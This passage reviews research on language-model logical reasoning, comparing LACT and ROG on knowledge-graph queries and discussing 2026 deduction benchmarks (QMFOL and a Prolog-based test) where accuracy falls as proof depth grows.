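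Xia and colleagues report that LACT generalises strongly to ip, pi, 2u and up, averaging 44.4 on them against 27.6 for QTO. They call these structures out of distribution because the older models' training sets lacked them, but LACT may have trained on all four, since its curriculum assigns a difficulty to all 14 structures. LACT also correctly decomposed about 96 per cent of queries from two further structures that they describe as previously untested. This is good evidence that LACT can decompose a new structure, but not that it then finds the right answers.

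In an ablation on FB15k, Llama 2's accuracy averaged over the 14 query structures was 41.4 per cent before fine-tuning, 60.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 65.8 when the training answers included the decomposition. Ordinary fine-tuning contributed about three times as much as decomposition. The curriculum helped most when combined with decomposition. On the pi structure, decomposition alone raised accuracy from 56.0 to 60.1 and the curriculum alone to 58.2, but the two together raised it to 79.3.

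Xia and colleagues also tested LACT with the complete graph available, which comes close to testing entailment in the strict sense. LACT correctly answered 97.0 per cent of 1p queries, 80.8 per cent of 3p and 62.6 per cent of up. Missing facts can't explain the errors on up, but the errors may not all be due to bad logic, because a query also counted as wrong if its retrieved facts did not fit into 4,096 tokens.

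ROG leaves even less of the logic to the language model. In the version that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Large Language Model Based Method for Complex Logical Reasoning*, a fixed procedure splits the query into single-operator steps, retrieves the surrounding facts and passes each intermediate result to the next step. It also replaces all names with identification numbers, so the model can't rely on what it learned in training about a person or place. On FB15k, ROG scores 81.4 on 1p, 67.7 on 2p and 62.0 on ip.

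The language model never receives a whole query, because the procedure combines the operators, as it does in an operator-by-operator encoder. A good score on a new structure would therefore not show that the model had learned to combine them. The ROG paper has no ablation that separates the contributions of retrieval, decomposition and the model. It also does not report answers found in the training graph separately from those that depend on missing facts, so the 81.4 could come largely from looking up known facts. Its scores are not comparable with LACT's. GQE, an early query encoder that both papers use as a baseline, scores 55.9 on 2p on FB15k in the ROG paper and 15.3 in the LACT paper.

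### Reasoning models in 2026

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Two benchmarks from 2026 put all the premises in the prompt and test these models on far longer proofs than older, shallow benchmarks did. One of the older benchmarks, PrOntoQA-OOD, which Saparov and colleagues introduced in 2023, covers six rules of deduction at depths and widths of 2 to 5.

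Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, generate English problems whose depth (the number of rules in the chain) and width (the number of extra conditions joined by "and" or "or") each range from 5 to 20. A small problem of this kind might state that every winner who is a citizen is a member, that every member is a fellow or a guest, and that Ada is a winner but not a guest. It follows that if Ada is a citizen, she is a fellow.

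Six reasoning models and two ordinary language models all became less accurate as depth and width increased. Irrelevant rules also lowered accuracy, though less for the strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Accuracy differed between topics, such as food and mathematics, even when the logical structure was identical, so even recent models do not fully separate logical form from subject matter.

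The other benchmark, from *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026), consists of problems written in Prolog, a programming language for logic, rather than in ordinary language. Each problem has rules such as "p holds of X and Y if q holds of Y and X and s holds of X", a list of facts, and a statement that the model must judge provable or not. Each conclusion has only one rule, so a solver never has to choose between rules. In the unprovable problems, one necessary fact is missing. The rules contain no negation.

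All eight models, released between February and April 2026, were nearly perfect on shallow problems, but most scored close to chance (50 per cent) beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 67 per cent at depth 20, while Claude Opus 4.7 was near chance at depth 22. Newer models may do better.

Deeper problems are also longer, growing from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22. To separate the effects of depth and length, the researchers asked four open models questions of different depths about the same texts.

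| Depth | Accuracy when text grows with depth | Accuracy with about 2,600 tokens at every depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 77.3 |
| 8 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

Text length affects accuracy even at depth 0, where the model only has to find one fact. When the text stays the same length, accuracy still falls by 17 points as depth increases.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned a robust general method of proof, but a model could apply a general rule correctly almost every time and still fail on these problems, because the proofs are longer than their depth suggests. Each rule can have several conditions, so the proof branches. At depth 10, a typical proof uses 95 rules and about 134 facts, or about 229 steps. If a model got each step right 99.7 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete only half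 of these proofs without an error. At depth 20, a proof has about 4,250 steps, and the model would have to make fewer than one error in 6,000 steps to complete half of the proofs.

The written reasoning suggests that the models often did not attempt the whole proof. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of 100 provable statements. It correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable ones, mostly because of a tendency to answer "no", and only 11 per cent of those explanations identified the missing fact. GPT-5.5 identified the missing fact in 34 of 84 correct rejections, judging by OpenAI's summaries of its reasoning.

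Four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth. A proof at depth 22 has about 5,600 steps, so they averaged fewer than four tokens per step, too few to write most steps down. Al-Negheimish and colleagues limited most models to 64,000 output tokens, which would have allowed about eleven per step. They did not test the models without written reasoning, so it is unclear how much it helped.
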